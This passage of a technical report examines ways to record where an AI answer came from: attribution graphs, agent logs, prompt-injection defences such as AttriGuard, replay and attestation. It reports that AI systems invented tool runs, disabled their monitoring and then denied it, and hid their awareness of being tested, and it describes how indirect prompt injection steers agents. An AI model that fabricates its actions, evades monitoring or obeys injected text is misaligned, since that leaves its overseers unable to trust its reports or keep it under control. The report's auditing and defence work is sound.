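Even a perfect list of training texts would not show how the model used them in a given run. In two 2025 papers, *Circuit Tracing* and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, researchers at Anthropic tried to chart the internal steps behind individual answers. They call the resulting chart an attribution graph.

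Besides attention, each layer of a transformer contains a block of units called neurons, which process the numbers for each token separately. Many neurons respond to several things that seem unrelated, so a list of active neurons is hard to interpret. The researchers build the graph in five steps:

1. They train a substitute for the neurons, called a cross-layer transcoder. It learns to reproduce the output of the neuron blocks with a much larger set of units called features, of which only a few are active at a time. Many features respond to one recognisable thing, such as the state of Texas.
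2. They run the original model on a prompt and note which features are active. Where the substitute's output differs from the original, they add the difference as an "error node", so that the totals match exactly. They copy the attention pattern from the original run.
3. They draw an edge from one feature to another if the first affects the second. Its strength is the activity of the first feature multiplied by a fixed weight. With the attention pattern held constant, the edges leading into a feature add up to its total input.
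4. They delete the weakest parts and label the remaining features by looking at texts that activate them.
5. They return to the original model, suppress or boost a group of features, and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts.

In one example, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. The graph showed features for Texas between "Dallas" and "Austin". When the researchers replaced them with features for California, the model answered "Sacramento". This is good evidence that the model used an intermediate step it had not written down.

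Another graph showed how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. One route estimated the sum, another computed its last digit, 5, and together they gave 95. When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it described the school method of carrying the one. That method is a correct way to add the numbers, but the graph showed no sign that the model had used it.

Such a graph could help settle whether the model calculated "€46 million" or recalled it, which no citation or chain-of-thought can do. If the model multiplied 50 by 0.92, features for those numbers should feed into features for the size and last digit of the product. If it recalled the figure, the strongest edges should run from "Northfield" and "revenue" to the answer, and suppressing the exchange rate should have little effect. Either finding would need to be confirmed with the same tests on the original model.

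### What the graphs leave unexplained

Without the error nodes, the substitute chose the same most likely next token as the original in only about half of cases. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, the substitute's error in reproducing the neurons' output was about a fifth of the total variation. Error nodes make the sums correct, but they are unlabeled, and any step of the answer may pass through them. Because the researchers copy the attention pattern, the graph also cannot show why the model attended to one document and not another. In the revenue example, this might be what decides between d1 and d2.

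Even when the numbers are good, people still have to interpret the graph. The researchers reported finding a satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and the published examples come from these successes. Outsiders can build such a substitute for an open model, as the interpretability company Goodfire did for GPT-2 Small in *replicating circuit tracing for a simple mechanism*, but not for a commercial assistant whose weights are secret.

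### The link to provenance polynomials

*Generalizing Backpropagation for Gradient-Based Interpretability* (Du et al., 2023) sets out some mathematics that attribution graphs and database provenance share. Backpropagation is the standard procedure for calculating the slopes used in training. It finds how strongly an input affects an output by multiplying the slopes along each route through the network and adding up the products.

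Suppose an input reaches the output by two routes. The slopes on one are a = 2 and b = 3, and on the other c = −5 and d = 1. The total effect is

a · b + c · d = 6 − 5 = 1

This formula has the same form as a provenance polynomial, with the network's edges as variables. Du and colleagues show that one can replace its addition and multiplication with the operations of another semiring, just as a database user can evaluate one polynomial for trust, access or the number of derivations. Taking the maximum instead of adding, and ignoring the signs, gives max(6, 5) = 6, the strength of the strongest route. A third semiring gives the entropy, which measures how evenly the effect is spread over the routes. Here it is about 0.99 bits out of a possible 1, so the two routes matter almost equally. The ordinary slope is only 1 because two strong effects nearly cancel, not because the connection is weak.

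The semiring laws also make the calculation feasible. A network with ten layers of 100 fully connected units has 10²⁰ routes from one input to one output. The distributive law lets software combine routes as it goes and process each of the roughly 90,000 connections only once. Du and colleagues used this method to study which parts of the language model BERT matter most when it matches a verb to a singular or plural subject.

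The analogy is imperfect. The plus sign in (d1 + d2) · r means that either document would be enough, while in a network it means that two effects add up, and the answer may need both. Slopes also describe the effect of very small changes, but deleting a document is a large change. The strongest route is therefore not a witness, and these sums don't show whether the network would still give the answer without it.

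### Several explanations for one answer

A more basic objection to all such work is that several explanations may fit the same behaviour. In 2025, Méloux and colleagues tested this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, using networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough to check every candidate explanation. Several parts of a network, or circuits, could each reproduce its behaviour on their own, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. If this also happens in large models, finding one convincing circuit for "€46 million" does not show that it produced the answer.

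Sometimes a model really does have more than one mechanism for producing an answer. If one reads the revenue from d1 and another reads it from d2, a good record should list both. More tests can also eliminate candidates, since two circuits may produce the same answer on the original prompt but different answers once the annual report and the press release give different figures. But tests can't always narrow the candidates to one. The networks in the 2025 study had so few possible inputs that the researchers could check them all, and several explanations still remained.

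Some of the ambiguity may come from the substitute model. According to Cammarata in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, the theory behind such substitutes is that a network that runs out of neurons combines unrelated things, and could have done so in many almost equally good ways. Researchers therefore train a second model to separate them, and study that model instead. Cammarata argues that this theory came from misreading early evidence and that researchers can study the neurons themselves.

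*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) provides measurements for this view from Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, an open model. Switching off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations at every step raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Most neurons had one main function, and short written descriptions predicted whether a neuron would fire in a given passage with 95% accuracy, compared with random text. Replacing a switched-off neuron with a simulation based on its description repaired 73% of the repairable damage.

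These results remove one source of arbitrariness, because the neurons belong to the model that gave the answer. They don't show that only one set of neurons can explain a given answer. An average loss can also hide the cases that matter here, because a weak activation that changes one answer from "50" to "46" would barely affect the average.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that an explanation may not have to be unique if it correctly predicts what the model will do and lets people control it. This seems right for engineering. Of the seven conditions, such an explanation could satisfy fidelity. But consistency requires the record to describe what happened in this run, and if two circuits predict equally well, their predictions can't show which one does.

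### Interpretability research in December 2026

The interpretability teams at two leading laboratories no longer aim mainly for a complete account of how a model works. In December 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Smith et al.) reported that Google DeepMind's team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to problems it could solve directly. In 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey) announced a similar shift at Anthropic, towards work likely to help with safety within about 18 months.

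The need to look inside the model is becoming more urgent. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the chain-of-thought of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Records based on written reasoning will therefore miss more. Anthropic's team also investigates incidents in which a model misbehaved, and often tries to find which part of the context led to the behavior, which is a provenance question about an action instead of an answer.

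Some newer work translates a model's internal numbers, called activations, into ordinary language instead of mapping every step. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One copy describes a set of activations in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activations from that description alone. The better the reconstruction, the more information the description must contain. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases in which the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output did not mention this.

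Such a description is not fully reliable for a provenance record because the training rewards reconstruction and does not explicitly reward accuracy. The description "recalling Northfield's revenue" might be true, or it might be a phrase that happens to help the second copy. The researchers therefore confirmed their main findings with other methods.

### Training texts and mechanisms under the seven conditions

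The table judges what each method could contribute to a record of "€46 million" when the figure came from model memory.

| Condition | Influence scores | Text matches | Attribution graphs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding | Possible if the developer stores the weights and the corpus | Identifies exact documents, but not the run | Possible, since each graph belongs to one prompt and one model |
| Consistency | No. The scores describe training and contain no steps of the run | No. The same words may have another origin | Partly, for steps that interventions confirm |
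| Completeness | No. Thousands of tiny influences fall below any threshold | No. Paraphrases are missing | No. Error nodes and attention remain unexplained |
| Fidelity | Doubtful. The effects of repeated facts don't add up | No | For the changes that researchers have tried |
| Sufficiency and minimality | No | No | Seldom tested for a whole graph |
| Typed relations | No | Only "contains the same words" | Partly. A graph can separate recall from calculation |
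| Integrity | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer | Depends on the developer |

The condition of sufficiency and minimality hardly makes sense for training texts. Testing it would require training a model on the listed documents alone, and a model trained on three articles about Northfield couldn't write a sentence. A workable version would keep the rest of the corpus fixed and ask which texts are enough for the model to learn the figure. Sindlinger and colleagues came close to this by removing all the sentences about a fact at once, but they needed a new training run.

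A graph may show that the model recalled the figure, and a search may find 40 articles that contain it, but neither method connects the features in the graph to the articles that formed them. Hohensinner and colleagues describe a traceable path from the question and the answer back to the training data as the overall goal of the field. Until someone can follow that path, a record could accurately label the figure "from model memory" and list the matching articles as possible sources. Even this requires the developer to open its corpus to searches, and readers to trust that the developer trained the model on that corpus.

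## Logs of tool calls and agent runs

In the revenue example, ordinary software fetched the exchange rate, so it can record exactly what it sent and received. No such record exists for anything the model recalled or worked out internally. Tool call logs matter more as assistants become agents, in which a model takes many actions in a row, such as searching, editing files or sending messages, before it answers.

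### Who can write the log

In a tool call, the model writes a request that names a tool and gives its arguments, the values the tool should work with. The calling software, which runs the model and manages its context, passes the request to the tool and adds the result to the context. The tool often runs on another company's server. An agent repeats this process until the model writes an answer that contains no request. Several parties could keep a record, but none of them sees the whole process.

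| Who writes the record | What they can see | What they cannot see |
|---|---|---|
| The model | Its context, including its own requests and the results it was given | Whether the tool really ran, or whether the result was changed on the way |
| The calling software | The context, the request, the result and the times | What happened inside the tool or the model |
| The tool | The request it received and its own work | The user's question (unless the request includes it), the other documents and the answer |
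| The operating system | Programs started, files opened and network connections made | What these were for, or what happened on other computers |

The calling software's log is usually the most useful because that software can record the most. The tool's log can independently confirm part of it. For example, if the assistant's operator later changed the exchange rate in its own log, the entry would no longer match the one kept by the company that runs the currency tool.

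### A log entry for the exchange rate

The calling software's log of the currency lookup could look like this:

```
{ "type": "tool_call", "id": "call_7", "time": "10:14:07.120",
  "name": "get_exchange_rate",
  "arguments": { "from": "USD", "to": "EUR" } }

{ "type": "tool_call_response", "id": "call_7", "time": "10:14:07.355",
  "result": "0.92" }
```

The shared identifier, call_7, matches the result to the request, which is necessary when an agent makes several calls at once. The arguments contain no date, so a reader can also spot a possible mistake. The assistant did not ask for the average rate for 2025, which an accountant would have used.

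A genuine log proves that the tool returned 0.92, but not that the answer used that number. The model could have recalled "€46 million" from its training, or multiplied by a rate it remembered. Any rate from 0.911 to 0.929 turns $50 million into €46 million after rounding, so the answer doesn't show where the figure came from. The log entry also doesn't prove that the result reached the model, because the calling software could have logged the result and then cut it from an overlong context.

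### Common formats for logs

OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording how software runs. It divides a run into spans, which are timed records of single operations, such as one call to a model. The entry above borrows its layout from a sample in OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, where a model looks up the weather in Paris. In these conventions, the token count is a recommended field, but the text of the messages is optional. If an operator leaves out the text, the log will contain the length of the prompt about Northfield but not the revenue figure in it.

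There are good reasons to leave full prompts out of logs. Prompts can contain private documents, passwords and personal data, so a record detailed enough for provenance is also a security risk.

The format is still changing. The database company Greptime (2026) lists changes to the AI conventions in every release from 1.37 to 1.41. Release 1.39 added the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect models to tools, and 1.40 added a span for document retrieval. Release 1.37 also renamed the field for the model's provider, so software that searches older logs has to look for both names.

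A list of spans shows what happened and when, but an investigator usually wants to follow connections between items. *PROV-AGENT* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) supports this by extending the W3C's PROV vocabulary with types for AI agents, tool runs, model calls, prompts and responses. A programmer adds one line of code above each tool, and the software then records the tool's inputs and outputs. A wrapper around the language model records each prompt and response, together with the model's name, provider and settings. If a tool relied on a model call, the software links the two.

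The system is intended for metal 3D printing at Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Sensors measure each printed layer, a physics model predicts the effects of several control options, and an agent based on GPT-4o chooses one of them. Each choice feeds into the next, so one bad decision can affect thousands of layers. With the records in one graph, an engineer can trace a strange decision back to the sensor data or forward to every later layer it affected. Souza and colleagues demonstrated such searches on a workflow that imitates the printing process, because the live connection to the sensors was not finished. They did not measure how often the searches find the true cause of an error.

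For Northfield, the forward search may be more useful. If the currency tool had returned wrong rates for an hour, the operator could list every answer whose run had received a wrong rate. The backward search from "€46 million" would return d1, d2, d3 and r alike, because all four were in the prompt. Souza and colleagues also describe a search for the reasoning behind a decision, but it retrieves the model's written response, which may not match how the model reached the decision.

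### Which relations a log can contain

*From Agent Traces to Trust* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) surveys 71 works on agent records and proposes a common scheme. It describes a run as a graph, called execution provenance. Each node is either an item with content, such as a document or claim, or an event, such as a tool call, and nine relations connect the nodes.

| Relation | When it holds | Example | How to establish it |
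|---|---|---|---|
| Use | The software supplied an item to a step | The model received d1, d2, d3 and r | Log |
| Generate | A step produced an item | The lookup produced r | Log |
| Update | A new version replaced an old one in the same place | A corrected answer replaces "€46 million" | Log, or comparison of versions |
| Trigger | Something made a step happen at all | The model's request started the lookup | Log or replay |
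| Depend on | A step would have gone differently without something | Without r, the model would have given another figure | Replay or data-flow tracking |
| Derive | One item's content is a transformation of another's | The 46 comes from 50 and 0.92 | Comparison of contents, or the agent's statement |
| Support | One item's content justifies another's | d1 justifies the dollar figure | Judgement, or the agent's statement |
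| Contradict | Two items cannot both be true | d2 gives the revenue as $60 million | Judgement, or the agent's statement |
| Invalidate | Later information makes an item unusable, though its record remains | Northfield withdraws the $50 million figure | Judgement, or the agent's statement |

PROV has Use, Generate and Derive with the same meanings, and weaker versions of Update, Trigger, Depend on and Invalidate. For example, an invalidated entity in PROV no longer exists, but a withdrawn revenue figure may still be in the assistant's files. Only Support and Contradict have no counterpart in PROV, because they require someone to compare what two texts say.

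Evidence tracing is a reduced view of the same graph. It keeps the Support, Contradict, Invalidate and Derive relations and drops the other five. It adds a "candidate" link where content passed from a source to a claim but nobody has judged whether the source supports the claim. Different runs can have the same evidence view. If one assistant looked up the rate once and another tried three times before the tool responded, both views would show an answer derived from d1 and r.

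The last column of the table implies that more detailed logging cannot reveal what a step depended on, because finding that out requires knowing what would have happened with different inputs. A step may receive ten documents and depend on only one, but a log of every token would still show all ten. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend that operators who want auditable agents keep fairly coarse logs and spend the money on tools to replay runs and people to judge support.

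The survey identifies three gaps. Few systems combine detailed provenance with several uses, such as checking claims, finding faults and blocking unsafe actions. None of the 25 benchmark entries it catalogues tests the whole chain from evidence and tool results to the final answer and error repair. None of the systems in its main comparison reports traces that are tamper-evident (later changes would show) or attested (a trusted device or party vouches for them).

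These findings apply to the works the survey covers. Wang and colleagues started from 15 publications and followed citations, so they could have missed commercial products that protect their logs without describing this in a paper. The gap in benchmarks is hard to close because a tester can't measure how complete a log is without knowing what is missing, which requires a second system that recorded everything. People can also disagree about the correct graph. One annotator might say the answer depended on the press release, while another might say it didn't because the annual report was enough.

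### Making missing entries visible

Many programs log a tool call only when the tool returns its result. If the program crashes after making the call but before getting the result, the log has no record of the call, although the tool may have acted. This hardly matters when the tool looks up an exchange rate, but it matters for a bank transfer, because an agent that finds no record of the transfer may send the money again.

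Zhang (2026), in *Agent libOS*, presents a system that runs agents and records each external action in stages:

1. The system works out exactly what the agent wants to do and to what.
2. It checks the agent's permissions and stores a record of the intended action before anything leaves the system.
3. It checks the permissions again and sends the request.
4. It records the outcome as committed, failed or unknown.
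5. It settles the agent's budget, for example for calls and data.

If the system crashes after the third stage, the log contains the intention but no outcome. When the system restarts, it marks the outcome as unknown. It does not repeat the request or treat the missing reply as evidence that nothing happened. If the service on the other end keeps receipts, the system can check for one.

Each type of action also has a list of the records it must leave, such as the permission, the result and the cost. The evidence counts as complete if all these records are present and linked, so a missing one is visible. This standard is narrower than the third of the seven conditions, which covers everything that influenced the answer. Zhang cautions that complete evidence does not mean the action was safe or the model's reasoning was correct. The system records no intention for an action that bypasses it,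 and an administrator with database access can alter the records.

Agent libOS also keeps a list of what went into each prompt. For every stored item it considered, the system records whether it included the item, why it omitted any item it left out, and whether it shortened the text. For Northfield, such a list might show that d1 went in word for word, d2 lost its second half, and d3 did not fit. It could also confirm that the 0.92 reached the model, which the tool-call entry alone does not show.

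### Testing what caused a tool call

A log may show that an agent read an email and then sent a message to a stranger, but not whether the user wanted the message sent or the email contained an instruction to send it. Attackers exploit this by hiding commands in web pages, emails and other text that agents read, a technique security researchers call indirect prompt injection.

He, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AttriGuard*, try to separate the two causes by experiment. They want to know how much the texts an agent has read steer it towards a tool call c, beyond supplying facts. They define this control effect as

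log p(c) − log p₀(c)

where p(c) is the probability of the call in the actual run, and p₀(c) is its probability if the same texts supplied only information and no steering. If both are 0.9, the effect is 0. If the probability falls from 0.9 to 0.01, the effect is about 4.5 (with natural logarithms), and the texts are the likely cause.

Commercial models often don't reveal these probabilities, so AttriGuard replays the step and checks whether the call appears again:

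1. The agent proposes a tool call, and AttriGuard holds it back.
2. A language model rewrites the texts that the agent has read. It turns computer-style structures into sentences, commands into reports and reasons into mere claims. An order to send a report, for example, becomes a neutral remark that the text calls for one.
3. The agent repeats the step with the rewritten texts. Its earlier actions stay the same, so the two runs cannot drift apart for other reasons.
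4. If the agent makes the same call with the same arguments, AttriGuard lets the original call through. If only the arguments differ, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's request. If the agent no longer uses that tool, AttriGuard blocks the call.

The currency lookup should pass this test, since the rewritten documents still give the revenue in dollars and the user still wants euros. Deleting the documents, as in the removal tests on prompts, might eliminate the lookup because there would be nothing to convert. That would wrongly suggest that a document had contained an instruction to run it.

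He and colleagues tested AttriGuard with four models, mainly on 882 attacks from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office, travel and banking tasks. None of the attacks with fixed wording succeeded. With AttriGuard, the agents did about 3% worse on ordinary tasks and used about twice as many tokens. When attackers knew the defence and could revise their text repeatedly, they succeeded in 6.6% of cases against AttriGuard with Gemini 2.5, compared with 29.5% to 82% against other defences that had done well on the fixed attacks.

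The result of such a test is good evidence, but not proof, that a text triggered a call. The agent may drop a call by chance, and a rewritten text may still steer the agent. The test also does not apply when the user asks the agent to follow instructions in a document, such as a to-do list. Nor does it apply when the attacker only wants to change the wording of an answer, for example with a hidden instruction to report Northfield's revenue as €60 million.

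### Following data during the run

Instead of testing a call after the model proposes it, software can attach labels to data and pass them on at every step, much like the colours in a dependency record. If a payment's recipient carries the label of an untrusted web page, the software can stop the payment. Wang and colleagues describe several such systems:

- Fides labels data by how secret and how trustworthy they are, and enforces rules about them while the agent runs.
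- Agent-Sentry tracks where the values in sensitive tool arguments came from.
- NeuroTaint analyses runs afterwards and tries to follow influence through summaries, inferences and stored memories, where the original words may have disappeared.

The language model is the weak point in this approach because it mixes everything in its context. The safe rule is to give its output the labels of all its inputs. Agent libOS follows a rule of this kind, even when the model seems to have ignored part of the context. The figure "€46 million" would then carry the labels of d1, d2, d3 and r. These labels help keep secrets from leaking, but as a list of sources they are no better than the whole prompt.

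CaMeL, another defence, does part of the work outside the model. It makes a plan from the user's request before the agent reads any outside text, then limits what that text can affect. In tests by He and colleagues, CaMeL also stopped every attack with fixed wording, but performance on ordinary tasks fell by about 20% and the agents used about five times as many tokens. The same researchers built AttriGuard, so an independent comparison would be useful.

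Tool use can improve provenance. If the assistant had used a calculator, the log would contain a call with the arguments 50 and 0.92 and the result 46. The multiplication would then be a recorded step, and readers wouldn't have to guess about the model's internals. The log would still not show whether the model took the 50 from the annual report, the press release or its memory, or whether it copied the calculator's result into the answer.

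### Logs and the agent's own account

An agent can also report its own actions, but the model writes that report, and it may describe actions that never happened. *Investigating truthfulness in a pre-release o3 model* (2025), by the research group Transluce, found that an early version of OpenAI's o3 often claimed to have run code although it had no tool for doing so. When users questioned the claim, the model defended it with invented details, such as a laptop on which it had supposedly done the calculation. ABC News reported in *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (October 2026) that an OpenAI agent had weakened the company's safety monitoring and then falsely denied it.

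Injected instructions make self-reports even less reliable. He et al. reject asking an agent why it made a call, because an agent following an attacker's text may produce a convincing justification for the call.

The calling software should write the log and store it where the agent cannot change or disable it. An operator can then automatically check the agent's statements against the log. For example, if the agent writes "I checked today's exchange rate" and the log contains no lookup, the statement is false, provided the log covers every way the agent could have obtained a rate. An agent that can run commands might fetch the rate from a website without using the currency tool, in which case the operating system's record of network connections would help.

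### What EU law requires

The EU's AI Act will require some operators to have logs. According to the European Commission's *Article 12* page, high-risk AI systems must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout their lifetime. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 12 Record-Keeping* reproduces the three purposes the logs must serve: helping to identify risks and substantial modifications, to monitor the system after it is on the market, and to monitor its operation.

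The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026 to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the timetable. The new date for these systems is 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. For AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices and machinery, the date is 2 August 2028, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 12*.

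An assistant that answers questions about company revenue would not normally count as high-risk, so its operator would have no duty under this article. Even for a high-risk system, the general duty concerns events relevant to risk and monitoring, and does not require the operator to record which source an output came from. A log showing that a credit-scoring system ran at 10:14 and reported no fault might serve those purposes without explaining how the system produced any of its scores.

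### The seven conditions

Suppose the operator stores the full text of every message in the Northfield run. Of the records considered so far that a reader can follow, this log comes closest to meeting the consistency condition, because the software writes entries as events happen. This applies only to the steps outside the model. The log records that the model received 0.92 and produced "€46 million", but not how it got from one to the other, unless it used a calculator.

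To bind an answer to the model and documents used, the log needs the exact model version, the settings, and a copy or digital fingerprint of each document. The provider can later change the model behind a name, and Northfield can replace the file behind a link to the annual report.

The log can include everything in the context, which is a large part of completeness, but it does not show which facts came from model memory. It is not minimal, because it lists d3 along with the documents that mattered. It also falls short on fidelity, because the log alone is not enough to predict how the answer would change with a different press release. However, it preserves the inputs someone would need to test this by replaying the run.

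Of the typed relations, the log can provide Use, Generate and some cases of Trigger, such as the model's request starting the lookup. Establishing support requires a reader's judgement, and establishing "computed from" requires either a logged calculation or an experiment.

Logs have no protection against tampering unless the operator adds it. Whoever keeps an ordinary log can edit, shorten or reorder it, and the person who checks an answer is often someone else. Signatures and hash chains can expose such changes, but they can't expose an entry that was false from the start, such as a rate of 0.92 logged without any call to the currency tool.

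## Proving that this model gave this answer to this input

Protecting a log against later changes doesn't help if the operator wrote down a model that never ran. A user who wants more than the operator's word needs evidence for one claim: model M, with settings S, turned context C into answer A. As a formula,

A = M(C, S)

where S includes the sampling rule, the number format and the seed for the random draws. Solberg (2026), in *Sable*, adds two requirements. A public commitment must fix the model's weights, and the provider must not choose the seed. Otherwise the provider could try one seed after another. If the model answers "€50 million" in 3% of runs, it takes about 33 attempts on average to get a genuine run with that answer.

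Providers can save money by running a smaller model than the one they advertise, or a version with more coarsely rounded weights (a quantized model). They can also shorten the context or return a stored answer to a similar question (Song, *FlashProve-Next*, 2026). *One Token Is Enough* (2026) reports that Gao and colleagues tested 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models, and that the outputs of 11 were statistically incompatible with the published weights. This doesn't prove bad intent, since a wrong setting could have the same effect, but a record naming the published model would be wrong either way.

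### Hashes and commitments

A hash function turns a file of any length into a short string, and the same file always gives the same string. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 characters. Changing one comma in Northfield's annual report would give a completely different string. Nobody knows a practical way to find two files with the same SHA-256 hash. A record can therefore identify the report by its hash, and anyone who has the file can check that it matches.

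A hash doesn't hide short texts. If an operator published the hash of "€46 million", anyone could hash "€1 million", "€2 million" and so on until one matched. A commitment prevents this by including a long random number:

commitment = hash(data, random number)

The operator publishes the commitment and can later reveal the data and the random number. A reader can then check that they produce the published string. The random number hides the data until it is revealed, and the hash function stops the operator from swapping in different data.

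A Merkle tree lets an operator prove that one block belongs to a file of weights without the waste of revealing the whole file. Software cuts the file into blocks, hashes each block, then hashes the hashes in pairs until only one is left, called the root. The proof needs only the block and one neighbouring hash per level, or 20 hashes for a million blocks.

A commitment shows that the weights haven't changed, but not that they belong to the model the provider advertises. The provider could have committed to a cheaper model from the start. If the advertised model's weights are published, a reader can check them against the commitment. Otherwise, someone has to test the committed model and vouch for it.

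### Why the same prompt can give different text

The most direct check is to run the model again on the same input and compare the answers. Random draws are not an obstacle if both runs use the same seed. But two runs can differ even if the software always takes the most probable token.

Because computers round, the order of additions can slightly shift a model's probabilities, so the replay record has to include that order. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines Lab, points out that rounding alone doesn't explain the variation. If a GPU, the type of processor that runs most language models, repeats one matrix multiplication 1,000 times on the same data, every result is identical to the last bit. But a server usually handles several users' requests together in a batch, and its kernels (the small programs that carry out each operation on the GPU) may divide up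 the additions differently for different batch sizes. The number of other people using the service can therefore change the last digits of the probabilities for a question about Northfield. A different type of GPU or a new version of the software can also change them.

These tiny changes matter only when two tokens are almost tied. If "46" has a probability of 0.95, it stays in first place. If "about" has 0.41207 and "roughly" has 0.41206, either may rank first, and choosing a different one changes the text on which every later token depends. *MarginGate* (2026) found that batch size rarely changed a token, and that when it did, the top candidates were close together.

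Lin and colleagues measured the overall effect while testing BLIP. They ran 500 pairs of questions and texts 50 times each on three commercial models, always asking for the most probable token. Depending on the model and the collection, about 1% to 7% of the outputs differed in wording from the most common output. The paper's nine figures for agreement in meaning range from 97% to 99.8% and average 98.8%, although it reports agreement of over 99%.

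Longer answers are likely to vary more, because each token is another chance for a near tie. If one token in a thousand flips, a 20-token answer changes in about 2% of runs and a 1,000-token answer in about 63%. A mismatch in a long answer is therefore weak evidence of cheating.

### Making reruns identical

One remedy is to write batch-invariant kernels, which add up the numbers for each token in the same order whatever the batch size. According to *LLM-42* (2026), vLLM and SGLang, two popular programs for running models on servers, have adopted this approach. It is slower, because a GPU works fastest when it can divide the additions to suit the batch.

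*LLM-42* proposes generating text with the fast kernels, then recomputing it in a fixed way before the user sees it. If a token differs, the software goes back and continues from the corrected text. *MarginGate* recomputes only the steps where the leading tokens are nearly tied. Rechecking 18.56% of the steps for Llama-3.1-8B and 15.05% for Qwen2.5-14B made whole answers repeatable. The method covers only runs that always take the most probable token, so it wouldn't work unchanged for an assistant that samples.

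If runs are repeatable, a verifier can check the replay record's files against the published commitments, use the record to rerun the model on the same type of hardware, and see whether the answer matches exactly. This takes about as much computation as producing the original answer and leaves little room for dispute.

Checks can also take less computation if several parties hold the model. In refereed delegation, two of them run the same computation. If their results differ, a referee finds the first step where they disagree and repeats only that step. The referee finds it by repeatedly halving the disputed range, which takes about 40 comparisons for a trillion steps. This works if at least one party is honest, but it still requires repeatable arithmetic.

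### Checks that tolerate small differences

A verifier who can't reproduce the arithmetic exactly can check whether the differences are small enough to come from rounding. Suppose the software samples by drawing a number between 0 and 1, and chooses "46" if the number is below 0.95 and "50" if it is between 0.95 and 0.98. With a shared seed, the verifier knows the number, and rounding could explain a mismatch between "46" and "50" if it was 0.95001 but not if it was 0.40. An honest provider will produce a few mismatches near such boundaries, while a provider running another model will produce more, and in places where rounding is a less plausible cause.

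*DiFR* (2025) uses a shared seed in a test of this kind. Within 300 tokens, it distinguished a model with weights rounded to 4 bits from the correct one with an AUC above 0.999. This means that, given a random output from each model, the test ranks the rounded model's output as more suspicious over 99.9% of the time. Anyone with an open model's weights can also check a provider without its help, by sending it questions with random sampling turned off and comparing its answers with those from their own copy.

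TOPLOC, an earlier method, compares the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally, as well as its words. The provider sends a compact fingerprint of some activations with the answer. The verifier runs the same model and checks whether its own activations match the fingerprint closely enough. Solberg contrasts this approximate, statistical check with an exact proof.

These methods are better suited to auditing a service than to establishing the origin of one short answer. "€46 million" has only a handful of tokens, far fewer than the 300 in the *DiFR* result, and many models would produce the same ones. A verifier can instead check a random sample of answers. If a provider substitutes a cheaper model in 10% of cases and each check is reliable, 44 checks have a 99% chance of catching it at least once. But this provides little evidence about any particular unchecked answer.

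The main obstacle to replay, exact or approximate, is lack of access. As Song points out, the customer of a closed model never has the weights, the full context and the seed. An auditor could receive them under a confidentiality agreement, but everyone else would then have to trust the auditor.

### Hardware that signs what it ran

Some processors can sign a statement about the software they run, so the provider doesn't have to hand over the weights. This is attestation, and in outline it works as follows:

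1. The manufacturer puts a secret signing key into each chip and certifies the matching public key.
2. When the protected program starts, the chip hashes its code. The program can then hash the weights as it loads them.
3. The chip isolates or encrypts the program's memory, so the owner of the machine can't read or change it through ordinary software.
4. The user sends a fresh random number, and the chip signs it together with the hashes. This prevents the operator from reusing an old statement.
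5. The user checks the signature and compares the hashes with published ones. The program can then sign each answer along with hashes of its context and settings.

Microsoft has rented out cloud machines with attestable Nvidia H100 GPUs since 2024. Apple introduced Private Cloud Compute the same year. An iPhone using it sends requests only to servers that provide a signed attestation that they are running software Apple has published. Both systems are mainly meant to protect privacy, but the same kind of signature could tie an answer to a model.

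Attestation takes little computation compared with a mathematical proof because the model runs once, with its usual arithmetic, and nobody has to reproduce the result. But the user has to trust the manufacturer, including, according to Song, its root keys, its firmware and the chip's resistance to side channels, which are leaks through things like timing or power use. A stolen key would let the thief sign statements about runs that never happened. The method also works only on chips with the necessary features, and Song notes that it doesn't extend to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium chips.

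The protection declared for H100 attestation also doesn't cover physical attacks, according to noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference*. This is a problem for provenance because the operator whom the user wants to check may own the machine.

Even a valid signature covers only what the chip and the program hashed. If the program loads the weights without hashing them, the user learns which program ran but not which model. The user also needs to know what the program does, so the provider must publish its code or let an auditor examine it. If the code cuts long documents in half before passing them to the model, the attestation will still be valid and the user may never know.

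### Proving a computation without revealing the weights

A zero-knowledge proof lets a reader check that a statement is true without learning anything else. Here, the statement is that the provider has weights that match a published commitment and that those weights produce answer A from context C.

It may seem impossible to check billions of multiplications without repeating them, but a random test can replace most of the work. Suppose a provider claims that

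P × Q = R, with P = (1 2 / 3 4), Q = (5 6 / 7 8) and R = (19 22 / 43 51)

where the slash separates the rows of each matrix. The last number should be 50. To test the claim, pick a random vector, such as v = (2, 3), and multiply it by Q, then by P:

- Q × v = (28, 38)
- P × (28, 38) = (104, 236)
- R × v = (104, 239)

The two final results differ, so R is wrong. Multiplying two matrices with 5,000 rows and columns the ordinary way takes 125 billion multiplications, while this test takes 75 million.

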